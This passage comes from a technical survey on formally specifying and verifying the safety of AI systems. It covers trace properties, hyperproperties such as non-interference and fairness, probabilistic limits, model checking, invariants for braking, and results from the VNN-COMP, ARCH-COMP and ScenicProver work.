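Watanabe and colleagues therefore specify the safety requirement in advance instead of learning it. Their underwater robot learns its task, such as visiting the shipwreck and the fish, from demonstrations, but people tell it beforehand to avoid the coral reefs. The learning program builds an automaton and simplifies it by merging similar states. Merging lets the automaton generalise, but it can also admit traces that nobody demonstrated, including ones through the reefs. The program enforces the safety rule throughout this process, and in the experiments the learned automaton never included unsafe behaviour.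 This approach seems right because a robot that learns its task imperfectly may do a poor job but still keeps away from the reefs. It works only if somebody has stated the safety rule correctly.

### What people mean by safe

So far the question has been how to formalise a requirement that everyone roughly agrees on. At the workshop behind *Science of Safe AI*, held in February 2025, participants found no single concise definition of safety and sorted the ones they had into three groups:

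- **Safety with respect to system states.** Some definitions are concrete, such as a car that never drives above the speed limit, and others are as broad as "avoiding harm".
- **Safety with respect to adversaries.** The system must withstand deliberate interference, usually within a stated model of what an attacker can do.
- **Safety with respect to people.** The system must explain its behaviour, its reasoning and its limits to the people who deal with it, who may otherwise perceive it as unsafe.

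The concrete definitions in the first group fit the trace definition easily. Definitions about adversaries mostly change the environment $E$ and leave the permitted set unchanged, as with the outsider who asks the assistant for a payslip. The third group fits least well.

The participants agreed that harm depends on context. A robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than one that spills it in the home of a person who needs assistance. One bad driver does less harm than a fleet of automated cars that all make the same bad decision.

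A trace can often include the context. The robot's state can record where it is and who lives there, and the rule can forbid spills only in some places. One can treat the fleet as a single system whose trace records every car at each moment. A rule can then forbid more than ten cars from braking for no reason within the same minute, which no rule about a single car could express.

The degree of harm remains difficult to express. A set of traces only separates permitted behaviour from forbidden behaviour, so a puddle and a broken hip can be classified the same way. STL margins do not solve this, because they measure how far a quantity is from a threshold. The depth of water on a floor, for example, does not measure how badly someone who slips is hurt. Designers can write several nested sets, such as "no spills", "no injuries" and "no deaths", and treat a violation of each differently. The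 workshop report leaves open which languages could combine absolute and statistical requirements, or capture something like perceived safety.

### Perceived safety and right answers for wrong reasons

The third group leads to the more basic objection that a trace property must treat executions with identical traces alike. Suppose two passengers take the same ride in cars that behave identically. Both cars brake late and never indicate that they have detected the lorry ahead, which terrifies one passenger but leaves the other calm. If the trace contains only speeds and gaps, a trace property can't distinguish the two rides. The workshop report adds that a model should count as unsafe if it makes a correct prediction for the wrong reasons, but the prediction alone doesn't reveal those reasons.

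Recording more is part of the answer. A car can log whether a passenger pressed the emergency button, what the display showed before the car braked, and how the passenger rated the ride. "The car displays every obstacle at least two seconds before it brakes for it" is an ordinary rule about traces, and following it would probably have reassured the second passenger. But these records are only indirect evidence of fear or trust. A frightened passenger may not press the button and may still give the ride five stars out of politeness.

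Richer traces also help to rule out decisions made for the wrong reasons, though less. Suppose a network recognises lorries partly by the crash barrier that usually stands behind them on motorways. The trace can include the network's internal activations, which contain everything that determined its output, but someone still has to decide which of several million numbers amount to "relying on the barrier". A rule that uses this predicate is only as good as that decision. If a language model writes out its reasoning, the trace can include that text too, but the text may not describe the computation that produced the answer.

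A wrong reason may also show up without any access to the network's internals. If the environment $E$ includes country roads, $\mathrm{Traces}(S,E)$ contains runs with a lorry and no barrier, and the car may fail to brake in some of them. The system then violates the ordinary distance rule, which does not refer to reasons. If $E$ contains only motorways with barriers, every trace may be safe, but a passenger could still fairly object to riding in a car whose braking depends on barriers. To support that objection, an engineer would show the network the same lorry with and without the barrier and compare the results, which takes two executions.

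## Requirements on several executions or on their probabilities

Some requirements compare executions with one another, and no set of permitted traces can express them. Suppose that a system producing only the trace $t_1$ is acceptable, and so is a system producing only $t_2$. Any trace property $P$ that permits both systems contains both traces, so it also permits a system that can produce either one:

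$$\{t_1\} \subseteq P \;\text{ and }\; \{t_2\} \subseteq P \quad\Rightarrow\quad \{t_1, t_2\} \subseteq P$$

If the combination is objectionable, no choice of $P$ gives the right verdict on all three systems.

For example, suppose the assistant's user may be secretly applying for another job, and her manager asks the assistant for a report. The assistant sends it and ends the email with "Best regards" if the user's files contain job applications and "Kind regards" if they don't. Neither email contains personal data. An assistant that always uses the same closing is harmless, whichever of the two it uses. But a trace property that permits both of these harmless assistants contains all four combinations of secret and closing, so it also permits the assistant whose closing reveals the secret.

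### Sets of permitted systems

Clarkson and Schneider's solution was to specify which sets of traces are acceptable, instead of which traces. A hyperproperty $H$ is a set of sets of traces, and

$$S \text{ satisfies } H \text{ in } E \quad\text{if and only if}\quad \mathrm{Traces}(S,E) \in H$$

Every trace property $P$ has an equivalent hyperproperty, the set of all subsets of $P$. Some hyperproperties have no equivalent trace property, such as any that contains $\{t_1\}$ and $\{t_2\}$ but not $\{t_1,t_2\}$.

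The requirement that the assistant broke is a version of non-interference, an old requirement in computer security. Secret inputs must not influence what an outsider can observe:

$$\forall t, t' \in \mathrm{Traces}(S,E):\quad \mathit{in}(t) = \mathit{in}(t') \;\Rightarrow\; \mathit{out}(t) = \mathit{out}(t')$$

Here $\mathit{in}(t)$ is everything the outsider sends during the run and $\mathit{out}(t)$ is everything the outsider receives. The manager sends the same message in both runs but receives different closings, so the two runs together violate the requirement.

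Non-interference is often too strict. An assistant that declines a meeting because the user has a doctor's appointment lets a private calendar influence its reply, which most users would want. The designer then has to list what the assistant may reveal, such as whether a time is free, and require two executions to have equal outputs only when those facts are also equal.

The formula also works only if the assistant makes no random choices. If the assistant picks its closing by tossing a coin, the manager learns nothing from it, but two runs with the same messages can end differently and violate the formula. A weaker version allows random choices and requires only that for every run with one secret, there is a run with the other secret in which the manager sees the same thing. If a developer then removes the coin toss and lets the files determine the closing, two of the four possible traces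 disappear and the closing reveals the secret. This weaker version is therefore not a trace property, because removing traces never makes a system violate a trace property.

Sogokon and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to cross a grid in the fewest possible steps without entering certain cells. One run shows whether the robot arrived, but not whether the system could also have produced a shorter run. If the shortest route is worked out from the map and takes 14 steps, though, "arrive within 14 steps" is an ordinary trace property. Comparison with other runs is necessary only while the length of the shortest route is unknown.

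### Similar applicants

A bank uses a neural network to approve or refuse loans. Each trace is short, consisting of the application, the values of each layer in order, and the decision. If the network is deterministic, the application determines the whole trace, so a statement about all pairs of traces is a statement about all pairs of applications.

Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, start from a definition of fairness that uses such pairs. They split an application $x$ into a sensitive part $x_s$, such as gender, and the rest, $x_n$:

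$$\forall x, x':\quad \lVert x_n - x'_n \rVert \le \varepsilon \;\wedge\; x_s \ne x'_s \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \mathrm{class}(f(x)) = \mathrm{class}(f(x'))$$

The network is $f$, and $\mathrm{class}$ picks the answer with the highest score. A refusal and an approval for two applicants who differ only in gender can together violate this formula, but a single refusal can't, even if it looks unjust.

The strictest version compares only applicants who are identical apart from the sensitive attribute, so a developer can satisfy it by not giving the network that attribute. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, consider this version overly simplistic for that reason. If postcodes correlate with ethnicity, a network that receives postcodes but not ethnicity can still treat ethnic groups very differently.

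Other comparisons are easier to defend. Seshia and colleagues mention monotonicity, which can be checked without deciding who deserves a loan: if applicant A earns more than applicant B and they are otherwise equal, the network must not refuse A and approve B.

### One picture or every picture

Local robustness, which concerns the surroundings of one picture, does not need a comparison. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) states it for a picture $x_0$ whose correct class is $c$:

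$$\forall x:\quad \lVert x - x_0 \rVert \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{class}(f(x)) = c$$

Both $x_0$ and $c$ are fixed in advance, so a single run on a slightly altered picture can refute the claim. The version in the previous section, which *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) also uses, replaces $c$ with the network's own answer for $x_0$. That answer is a constant once an engineer has run the network on $x_0$.

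Global robustness has no such reference point. Its simplest form requires any two similar pictures to receive the same class:

$$\forall x, x':\quad \lVert x - x' \rVert \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{class}(f(x)) = \mathrm{class}(f(x'))$$

As Boetius and Leue point out, a network can give the same class to every two similar inputs only if it gives the same class to all inputs. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 255 and two pictures count as similar if no value differs by more than 1. A picture of a pedestrian can then be turned into a picture of an empty road in 255 steps, each between similar pictures. The class must stay the same at every step, so both pictures must have the same class. The same argument applies to any other two pictures.

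Researchers have repaired the definition in several ways. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, limit how much an output may change instead of forbidding a change of class:

$$\lVert x - x' \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; |f_\ell(x) - f_\ell(x')| \le \delta$$

where $f_\ell$ is one of the outputs and the norm is the largest difference in any single input value. This suits controllers. A cruise control that brakes gently at a gap of 20.0 metres should not brake hard at 19.9.

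For classifiers, Athavale and colleagues require that if the network classifies $x$ with confidence above a threshold $\kappa$, every similar input must get the same class. Confidence here is the highest probability the network assigns to any class. The network may therefore change its answer near the boundary between two classes, provided that its confidence there does not exceed $\kappa$.

Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, found the 2024 definition too restrictive for some networks that seemed intuitively secure, and proposed a version in which a difference counts only if both answers are confident. If $\kappa = 0.8$ and a network calls one picture an obstacle with confidence 0.9 and a similar one an empty road with confidence 0.55, the pair violates the 2024 definition but not the 2026 one. The weaker version seems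 reasonable if a person reviews the unsure answers, but nobody has time to do that for a car travelling at 100 kilometres per hour.

A network that is never confident automatically satisfies any requirement that applies only above a confidence threshold. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) searched for the lowest confidence above which networks built from logic gates are robust. For the larger input changes on one income data set, no valid input produced the confidence that the search returned, so the guarantee held trivially.

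### Running two copies side by side

A requirement on pairs of traces becomes an ordinary safety property of a larger system that contains two copies of the original. For the assistant, both copies receive the same messages from the manager, but the files contain job applications in only one of them. Each state of the larger system consists of a state of each copy. The rule is that the two copies always send the manager the same text, and a bad prefix ends at the first step where the texts differ. (A copy that simply takes longer to reply would also count, so the designer has to decide whether the manager can observe timing.)

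For a neural network, Athavale and colleagues duplicate every neuron and connection. They then ask a solver to find two inputs that satisfy

$$x \text{ is similar to } x' \;\wedge\; \mathrm{conf}(f(x)) > \kappa \;\wedge\; \mathrm{class}(f(x)) \ne \mathrm{class}(f(x'))$$

If the solver proves that no such inputs exist, the network has the property.

Boetius and Leue generalise the construction. One small network generates the inputs to compare, copies of the original network process them, and another small network computes a number that is negative exactly when the outputs violate the requirement. An existing verifier then only has to prove that this number is never negative. The small networks are built by hand rather than trained, using exact operations such as $\max(a,b) = \max(a-b,\,0) + b$, which a standard neuron can compute. Boetius and Leue left experiments for later work.

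Seshia and colleagues wrote in 2018 that properties of this kind are in theory not much harder to verify than ordinary safety properties. This is true of the translation, which only doubles the size of the system, but solving the resulting problem can take far more computation. If a model has 1,000 states, a pair of copies can have a million. A ReLU, the usual artificial neuron, passes on positive inputs and outputs zero for negative ones, so 50 of them have at most $2^{50}$ on-off patterns, or about $10^{15}$. Two copies have up to $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. Networks use only some of these patterns and solvers skip many more, but deciding even the common single-run properties is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every instance.

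### What verifiers have managed

Athavale and colleagues tested their 2024 method on four networks with up to 50 neurons, each trained on a public data set. The network trained on German credit records was robust above a confidence threshold of 0.75, which the program found in 45 seconds. The results of the fairness checks varied more. The COMPAS network in the table was trained on data about COMPAS, a commercial tool that judges and parole officers use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend.

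| Data | Sensitive attribute | Confidence above | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | Gender | 0.5 | Proved fair | 10 seconds |
| German credit | Age | 0.5 | Proved fair | 11 seconds |
| COMPAS | Gender | 0.5 | Counterexample | 7 seconds |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.5 | Counterexample | 18 seconds |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.99 | Counterexample | 26 seconds |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.999 | Proved fair | 171 minutes |

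The proof in the last row took about 400 times as long as the counterexample above it. It also guarantees very little, since it covers only predictions that the network makes with almost complete confidence.

The solver approximates the confidence, and the approximation can be off by up to 0.171 for a network with three outputs like this one. Athavale and colleagues therefore ran the real network on the counterexample and measured a confidence of 0.969. The network is unfair below that level and fair above 0.999, but they could not determine whether it is fair between the two.

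Newer methods are faster because they track the difference between the copies. Suppose a neuron's input lies between 0 and 1 in both copies. Bounding each copy separately shows only that the two outputs differ by at most 1. But if we also know that the inputs differ by at most 0.01, then the outputs do too, because a ReLU never increases a difference. Athavale and colleagues carry such bounds through the whole network. They report that earlier global methods were limited to 15 ReLUs, while their 2026 tool handles networks with 500 ReLUs, or with six layers of 50, and up to 561 inputs. Their tests included a network that classifies particles at CERN and one that recognises human activity from wearable devices.

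The bounds are deliberately too wide, so a proof is reliable but an alarm may be false. An engineer can check an alarm by running the network on the two reported inputs. Fukuda and colleagues reduce false alarms by splitting the problem into cases by whether a neuron's input is larger in the first copy or the second, and bounding each case separately. On 817 problems, from aircraft collision avoidance to traffic signs, their tool solved more of them and ran faster than tools that split on the neurons of a single copy. It can still fail to prove that a robust network is robust.

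All these networks are small. The largest in the global robustness results of Athavale and colleagues have hundreds of neurons. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* reports that verifiers for single-run properties struggle beyond a few million neurons. These methods are far from able to check a current language model for fairness or secrecy across all inputs.

### The same traces with different probabilities

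Take two cars that can each produce the same two traces, *far*, *near*, *stopped* and *far*, *near*, *collided*. The first car collides with probability 0.5 and the second with probability one in a billion. Trace inclusion calls both unsafe. A hyperproperty can't separate them either, because it depends only on the set of traces, and the sets are equal. (One could record the probability of each step in the state, which would make the sets different.)

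A probabilistic requirement limits how likely a violation is. For a safety property $P$ and a limit $p$, it is

$$\Pr\nolimits_{S,E}\big(\text{the trace has a bad prefix for } P\big) \;\le\; p$$

With $p$ set to one in a million, the second car meets the requirement and the first does not. If every possible step has a positive probability, then so does every bad prefix that can occur, so setting $p = 0$ is equivalent to the original requirement that no bad prefix occur.

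This equivalence does not extend to liveness. Suppose an assistant answers an open request with probability 0.1 at each step. The trace in which it never answers is possible, so the system violates "every request is eventually answered" as a trace property. But that trace has probability $0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \times \ldots = 0$, so most people would be satisfied with the system.

The limit also needs a time period. A car with a fixed chance above zero of colliding in each hour will collide with probability 1 if it drives for ever, so it could not meet a limit below 1 on infinite traces. Aviation standards use rates instead. Sogokon and colleagues cite a standard for unmanned aircraft under which the risk limit should be no stricter than the accepted fatality rate of general aviation, measured in deaths per 100,000 flight hours. Rates also make it easier to judge a fleet. At one collision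 in a billion hours, a million cars that each drive 400 hours a year would have one collision every two and a half years on average.

A probability requires more from the environment model than a list of what can happen, because someone has to estimate how often it happens. Network B fails only when the obstacle stands against a low sun. If that happens on one drive in a billion, the car meets a limit of one in a million. On a road that faces the evening sun it might collide every day. An average over all roads hides this, so a stricter requirement applies the limit to each environment $e$ in some range $\mathcal{E}$:

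$$\max_{e \in \mathcal{E}}\; \Pr\nolimits_{S,e}\big(\text{the trace has a bad prefix for } P\big) \;\le\; p$$

The maximum is also the right choice for an attacker, who doesn't pick messages at random.

### Models that sample their output

Language models usually choose each token, a word or part of a word, at random from a distribution that they compute. If token $i$ has the score $z_i$, its probability is

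$$\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Since $e^{z_i}$ is positive for any score, every token has a nonzero probability, and so does every text up to the maximum length. An email that sends a payslip to a stranger might contain 20 tokens with a probability of one in a thousand each. The whole email then has a negligible probability of $10^{-60}$, but the trace is still possible. Unless something outside the model prevents such emails, the assistant violates the rule on personal data under the trace definition, and so does every other assistant that samples in this way. Because this definition doesn't distinguish a carefully trained model from a carelessly trained one, a limit on the probability of a violation is a more useful requirement for the model itself.

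Developers often exclude unlikely tokens before sampling, and numerical rounding turns some tiny probabilities into zero. Both reduce the set of possible traces. But which tokens are removed depends on all the preceding text, so it is hard to show that a particular email has become impossible.

They can also remove the randomness by always taking the most likely token. Each input then has one continuation, but the output may reveal more about a secret. Suppose the model signs off with "Best regards" with probability 0.51 if the user is applying for another job and 0.49 if not, and uses "Kind regards" the rest of the time. The manager would need thousands of sampled emails to be confident of the secret, but only one if the model always takes the most likely token. A probabilistic version of non-interference rules out both cases by requiring the distribution of outputs, rather than each output,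 to be the same whatever the secret is, perhaps with a small tolerance.

A probability limit for one message can be too weak for a whole conversation, because small chances add up. A request with a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand independent attempts. The limit should therefore cover everything one outsider can send, and testers who estimate the probability of success from repeated runs have to include persistent attackers.

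### How Seshia and colleagues classify network properties

Seshia and colleagues sorted the properties that people had proposed for neural networks by whether one trace is enough to reveal a violation:

| Class | Properties |
|---|---|
| Trace properties | Most temporal-logic rules for a whole system; relations between an input and its output; robustness around a fixed input; whether a run activated a certain neuron |
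| Hyperproperties on pairs of traces | Robustness for all inputs; monotonicity; giving the same answer when a car moves within the picture |
| Hyperproperties that involve probabilities or many traces | Fairness; average-case robustness; assumptions about the distribution of inputs; some measures of how thoroughly tests cover a network |

Fairness belongs in two rows. The rule that similar applicants be treated alike contains no probabilities, and a single pair of executions can show that a system violates it. Demographic parity, which Seshia and colleagues also discuss, requires every group to have the same probability of approval, so a pair of executions is not enough to show a violation. The two requirements can conflict. A bank that approves the richest half of one group and the poorest half of another satisfies parity but treats similar applicants differently. If the bank looked only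 at income, it would treat similar applicants alike but violate parity whenever the groups earn different amounts.

Comparing two versions of a network fits the table less neatly. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) includes among its properties equivalence, which requires two different networks to give similar outputs for the same input. A company might want this before replacing a network in its cars. The two traces come from different systems, so a verifier puts the old network in one copy and the new one in the other.

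The middle row is useful when nobody can define the right answer. It includes the test with and without a crash barrier, which doesn't require a formula that defines "lorry". Engineers still have to add some pictures with known answers, because the network that always reports an empty road passes every test in that row.

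## Checking before deployment that every trace is safe

To prove that a system satisfies a safety property, it is enough to show that the system can never produce a bad prefix. Bad prefixes are finite and an automaton can recognise them, so a verifier can search for one finite path that produces a bad prefix instead of checking infinitely many infinite traces.

### Searching for a path to a violation

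Suppose the assistant puts its emails into an outbox that holds one message, and a mail program sends them a little later. Once the user revokes access, the assistant can't write new emails. The model has four states, because the outbox is either empty or full and access is either on or off. The rule is again that no email goes out after the user revokes access.

A model checker is a program that runs such a model together with the automaton for bad prefixes. A combined state $(s,q)$ consists of a state $s$ of the model and a state $q$ of the automaton, and each event changes both. The program lists everything it can reach in one event, then in two, and so on:

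$$\mathrm{Traces}(S,E) \subseteq P \quad\text{if and only if}\quad \text{no reachable } (s,q) \text{ has } q = \textit{violated}$$

(This assumes that every run of the model can continue, if only by waiting. A fine automaton is good enough, because the search covers runs of every length.) Here the search finds a violation after three events:

| Event | Outbox | Access | Automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
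| (start) | empty | on | *active* |
| *draft* | full | on | *active* |
| *revoke* | full | off | *revoked* |
| *send* | empty | off | *violated* |

The path *draft, revoke, send* is a counterexample. The email was already in the outbox when the user revoked access. A developer can replay the three events. Because the search goes one step at a time, no shorter violation exists. For a liveness property, the counterexample would be a path into a loop that the system can repeat forever.

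The developer can repair the program by making it empty the outbox whenever access is revoked. The search then ends after reaching three of the twelve combined states. None of them contains *violated*, so no run of any length breaks the rule. In the model, the assistant can draft an email at any time while it has access, so the result holds whichever language model writes the emails, provided the mail program actually empties the outbox.

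Real models are much larger. Thirty yes-or-no variables give about a billion states, and the automaton multiplies that number. Model checkers therefore often represent large sets of states by formulas, or use a solver to check whether a violation is possible within a fixed number of steps, for example 50. The second method is good at finding bugs, but even if it finds none, a violation could still occur after step 50.

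### Proof by invariant

A car's position and speed can take infinitely many values, so no program can list its states one by one. A proof can use an invariant instead. Let $I$ be a set of combined states that meets three conditions:

$$\text{every initial state is in } I$$

$$x \in I \text{ and } x \to x' \;\Rightarrow\; x' \in I$$

$$\text{no state in } I \text{ contains } \textit{violated}$$

The system starts in $I$ and no step leads out of $I$, so the system never reaches *violated*. Each condition concerns at most one step, so the proof covers runs of any length.

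Finding $I$ is the hard part. For the repaired assistant, "the automaton is not in *violated*" fails the second condition because it allows a state with a full outbox after a revocation. The rule has not been broken in that state, but the next event can break it. The repaired program never reaches the state, so $I$ can safely exclude it. A stronger $I$ works, requiring that the automaton is not in *violated* and that, if it is in *revoked*, access is off and the outbox is empty.

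Alpern and Schneider organised such proofs around the automaton. The prover attaches a condition to each automaton state. Here, *revoked* gets "access is off and the outbox is empty", and *active* gets no restriction. Whenever the program acts from a state that meets the current condition, its new state must meet the condition attached to the automaton's next state. Their safety automata have no *violated* state and no move for a forbidden event, so the prover must also show that no such event occurs.

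### When the car must recognise the obstacle

The braking example needs the same kind of strengthening. Suppose the car must never come closer than 5 metres to a stationary obstacle. "The car is at least 5 metres away" is not a usable invariant, because a car 6 metres away travelling towards the obstacle at 20 m/s satisfies it but will violate it within a tenth of a second.

At 20 m/s with a deceleration of 8 m/s², the car needs $20^2/(2 \times 8) = 25$ metres to stop. If half a second passes between the picture and the brakes engaging, it travels another 10 metres. Adding the 5-metre margin gives 40 metres, so the network must recognise the obstacle from at least that far away.

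The invariant behind this calculation is

$$d - v\,r - \frac{v^2}{2b} \;\ge\; 5$$

where $d$ is the distance to the obstacle, $v$ the speed, $b$ the deceleration and $r$ the time left until the brakes engage. The left side is the distance at which the car would come to rest if the network recognised the obstacle now, or has already done so. It behaves differently in the three phases of the approach:

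- Before the network reports the obstacle, $r$ stays at 0.5 seconds while $d$ shrinks. The left side therefore falls by 20 metres every second.
- During the delay, $d$ and $v\,r$ shrink at the same rate, so the left side is constant.
- During braking, $r$ is zero. The derivative of $d$ is $-v$, and the derivative of $v^2/(2b)$ is $2v(-b)/(2b) = -v$ as well, so the left side is again constant.

If the inequality holds when the network reports the obstacle, it holds until the car stops. At that point $v$ and $r$ are zero, so the inequality becomes $d \ge 5$. The guarantee therefore fails only if the network reports the obstacle too late.

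The distance depends strongly on speed and grip:

| Speed | Deceleration | Travelled during delay | Braking distance | Latest recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 8 m/s² | 5 m | 6.25 m | 16.25 m |
| 20 m/s | 8 m/s² | 10 m | 25 m | 40 m |
| 30 m/s | 8 m/s² | 15 m | 56.25 m | 76.25 m |
| 20 m/s | 4 m/s² (wet road) | 10 m | 50 m | 65 m |

The calculation also assumes that the car doesn't speed up during the delay. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues, 2023) uses a formula that allows for acceleration. It adds the extra distance the car travels by accelerating and computes the braking distance from the higher speed. If the car can accelerate at 2 m/s², the distance rises from 40 metres to 42.8.

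At 20 m/s, a car whose camera takes a picture every tenth of a second moves 2 metres between pictures, so the last picture before the 40-metre point shows the obstacle at 40 to 42 metres. The rule about the whole car therefore requires the network to recognise the obstacle in every such picture when the car is travelling at this speed on a dry road. The network can miss the obstacle at 60 metres without causing harm, but recognising it only at 20 metres is too late.

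The controller also has to keep braking once it has started. If it releases the brakes whenever the network stops detecting the obstacle, the network must detect the obstacle in every later picture too. A controller that always brakes to a standstill avoids this, but one false detection will stop the car on an empty motorway.

### Neural controllers in a loop

Proving that the network meets its requirement is difficult because the requirement is about images. Verification tools have made more progress with controllers that receive a few numbers, such as speed and distance, and return a command. The usual method is reachability analysis, which tracks a set of states through time instead of a single run.

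The analysis starts with ranges for the initial state, such as a speed between 30 and 30.2 m/s. The tool computes a set that contains every command the network could give for these states, then a set that contains every state the car could reach by the time of the next command, and repeats the two steps. If none of the sets of car states includes a forbidden state, the system is safe for the period analysed.

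These sets are usually larger than necessary. As with two copies of a network, a tool that bounds each quantity separately ignores how the quantities depend on each other. The resulting errors accumulate over the steps, so the computed set may eventually include a collision that no real run could reach. Tools reduce the problem by recording these dependencies, or by splitting the initial ranges into smaller pieces and analysing each one. If the set still includes a forbidden state, the answer is "unknown" unless a simulation finds a real violation.

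An annual competition for this kind of system had four tools and twelve benchmarks in 2026, as Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe. These are some of the results of CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich:

| Problem | Controller | CORA's result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control keeps a safe distance for 5 seconds | 5 layers of 20 neurons | Proved | 3.2 s |
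| Quadrotor reaches a given height and stays there, within 5 seconds | 3 hidden layers of 64 | Proved | 33 s |
| Robot avoids an obstacle and reaches its goal in 6 seconds, standard training | 2 hidden layers of 64 | Proved | 412 s |
| The same robot task, robust training | 2 hidden layers of 64 | Proved | 2.3 s |
| Aircraft avoids another under the worst pilot response, initial climb rate −19.5 ft/s | 9 networks with 5 hidden layers of 20 | Proved | 0.12 s |
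| The same aircraft problem at −22.5 ft/s | The same 9 networks | Violation found | 0.06 s |
| Spacecraft keeps to its speed limit for 40 seconds | 2 hidden layers of 256 | Unknown | 95 s |

In the cruise control problem, the lead car starts 79 to 100 metres ahead and suddenly slows down. The following car must keep a gap of at least 10 metres plus the distance it travels in 1.4 seconds, a total of 52 metres at 30 m/s. The proof covers every combination of starting positions and speeds in the given ranges, which no number of simulations could do. It covers only the first five seconds, and it doesn't apply if the lead car brakes harder than the problem assumes.

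Of the 23 problem instances in its table, CORA proved 14, found violations in seven and left two open. One of the 14 proofs, for a pole balanced on a cart, required shrinking the starting ranges to 40% of their intended width. The spacecraft problem shows the method's weakness, because its simulated runs looked stable but the computed set grew until it was useless.

The two robot controllers have the same size and task, but the proof for one took about 180 times as long as the proof for the other. The controller with the faster proof was trained using sets of states instead of single states. For controllers this small, it therefore seems worth choosing a training method with the later proof in mind.

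All these controllers have at most a few hundred neurons, and the physical systems have at most twelve state variables. Sasaki and colleagues write that most work still verifies networks in isolation, and that reasoning about their use in physical systems is a key challenge.

### Networks checked in isolation

The competition for verifying neural networks in isolation uses much larger networks. For each problem, tools try to determine whether a certain range of inputs can lead to a forbidden output. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported eight teams and 25 benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) listed 13 tools and 30 benchmarks, with 3,618 problems on 553 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bounds on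 each neuron with case splitting on graphics processors.

The networks ranged from about 100 parameters, in a benchmark designed to test the verifiers, to 138 million, in an image classifier. The larger figure is less impressive than it looks because many of the image problems concern small changes to a single picture, and the organisers allowed six hours for just 18 problems on the largest network.

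One benchmark comes close to the braking requirement. A generator network produces a camera image of a vehicle at a chosen distance, and a second network processes the image. A verifier treats the two as one network with five inputs, including the distance, instead of thousands of pixels. The requirement to cover every image with the obstacle 40 to 42 metres away then becomes a range for one input. The proof would cover only images that the generator can produce, so network B would pass if the generator never produced images with a low sun.

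Verifiers can be wrong too. Bak and a colleague built the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, in two months with an AI coding assistant, which raises the question of how to check the verifier itself. The competition gave 10 points for a right answer and deducted 150 for a wrong one, but it could usually detect a false claim of safety only if another tool found a valid counterexample. Another entrant, SobolBox, reported properties as proved on the basis of samples, and these results are unsound according to its own description.

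Most verification algorithms reason about exact real numbers, but the network runs with rounded ones, so an input very close to the boundary may count as a violation on one computer and not on another. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance in the specification, so a proof and a counterexample for the same problem could both count as correct. In 2026 the organisers required counterexamples to meet the input conditions exactly and specified which software computes the output. This makes the results reproducible, but as Ladner and colleagues acknowledge, borderline cases still depend on the chosen software.

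### Combining proofs with simulation

For a car with a camera, neither kind of tool can prove the whole requirement. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) combines proofs for some parts of a system with simulation for the rest. It builds on Scenic, a programming language for describing random scenes, such as a road with a certain mixture of weather and vehicles.

A trace in ScenicProver is a finite sequence

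$$(e_0, v_0),\ (e_1, v_1),\ \ldots,\ (e_m, v_m)$$

where $e_i$ is the state of the environment and $v_i$ contains all the inputs, outputs and memory of the system's components. The Scenic program draws the first scene at random. The components respond, a simulator draws the next state of the environment, and this continues until the run ends. $\mathrm{Traces}(S,E)$ thus becomes a probability distribution over traces.

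In ScenicProver, the user divides the system into components and writes a contract for each one. A contract has an assumption $A$ and a guarantee $G$, both written in temporal logic for finite traces with numerical comparisons, and a trace satisfies it if $A \Rightarrow G$ holds. Evidence for a contract consists of a lower bound on the probability that a random trace satisfies it and a confidence in that bound. This evidence can come from simulated tests, proofs checked by the program Lean 4, and assumptions the user states explicitly.

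To combine two contracts, the tool adds their possible failure rates. If one holds with probability at least $p_1$ and the other with at least $p_2$, both hold together with probability at least

$$p_1 + p_2 - 1$$

This is true even if the failures are related. But the two confidences are multiplied, so the pieces of evidence must have been obtained independently.

The main case study is an emergency brake that must keep the car more than 5 metres from the car ahead. Three sensors estimate the distance, and the system uses the median. The radar is accurate to 0.1 metres if the car ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide, and the laser is equally accurate when there is no rain or snow. The third sensor represents a learned camera system and has no guaranteed accuracy.

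The median of three numbers always lies between any two of them. When the radar and the laser are both accurate, the median is therefore accurate too, whatever the camera reports. The proof needs no knowledge of the learned network. It covers 35% of the scenes, so ScenicProver could use all its simulation time on the other 65%.

After eight hours, the estimated distance was accurate throughout a run with probability at least 95.59%. Vin and colleagues assumed that the brakes work as specified with probability at least 99%, each figure at 99.9% confidence. Together these give

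$$0.9559 + 0.99 - 1 = 0.9459$$

at about 99.8% confidence. Without the sensor guarantees, eight hours of simulation gave only 91.55%, and the combined method had passed that figure within 15 minutes.

A bound of 94.59% still allows a failure in about one run in 18, which is too many to justify using this car. More simulation would not help much, since the distance was inaccurate at some point in 197 of the 3,643 completed test runs outside the guaranteed conditions. The calculation uses 99% for the brakes, so more evidence about the sensors could not raise the total above 99%. The case study is best read as a demonstration of how to keep track of the evidence. An engineer can trace the final number back to each test, proof and assumption, and after a change to the camera software only the affected contracts need new evidence.

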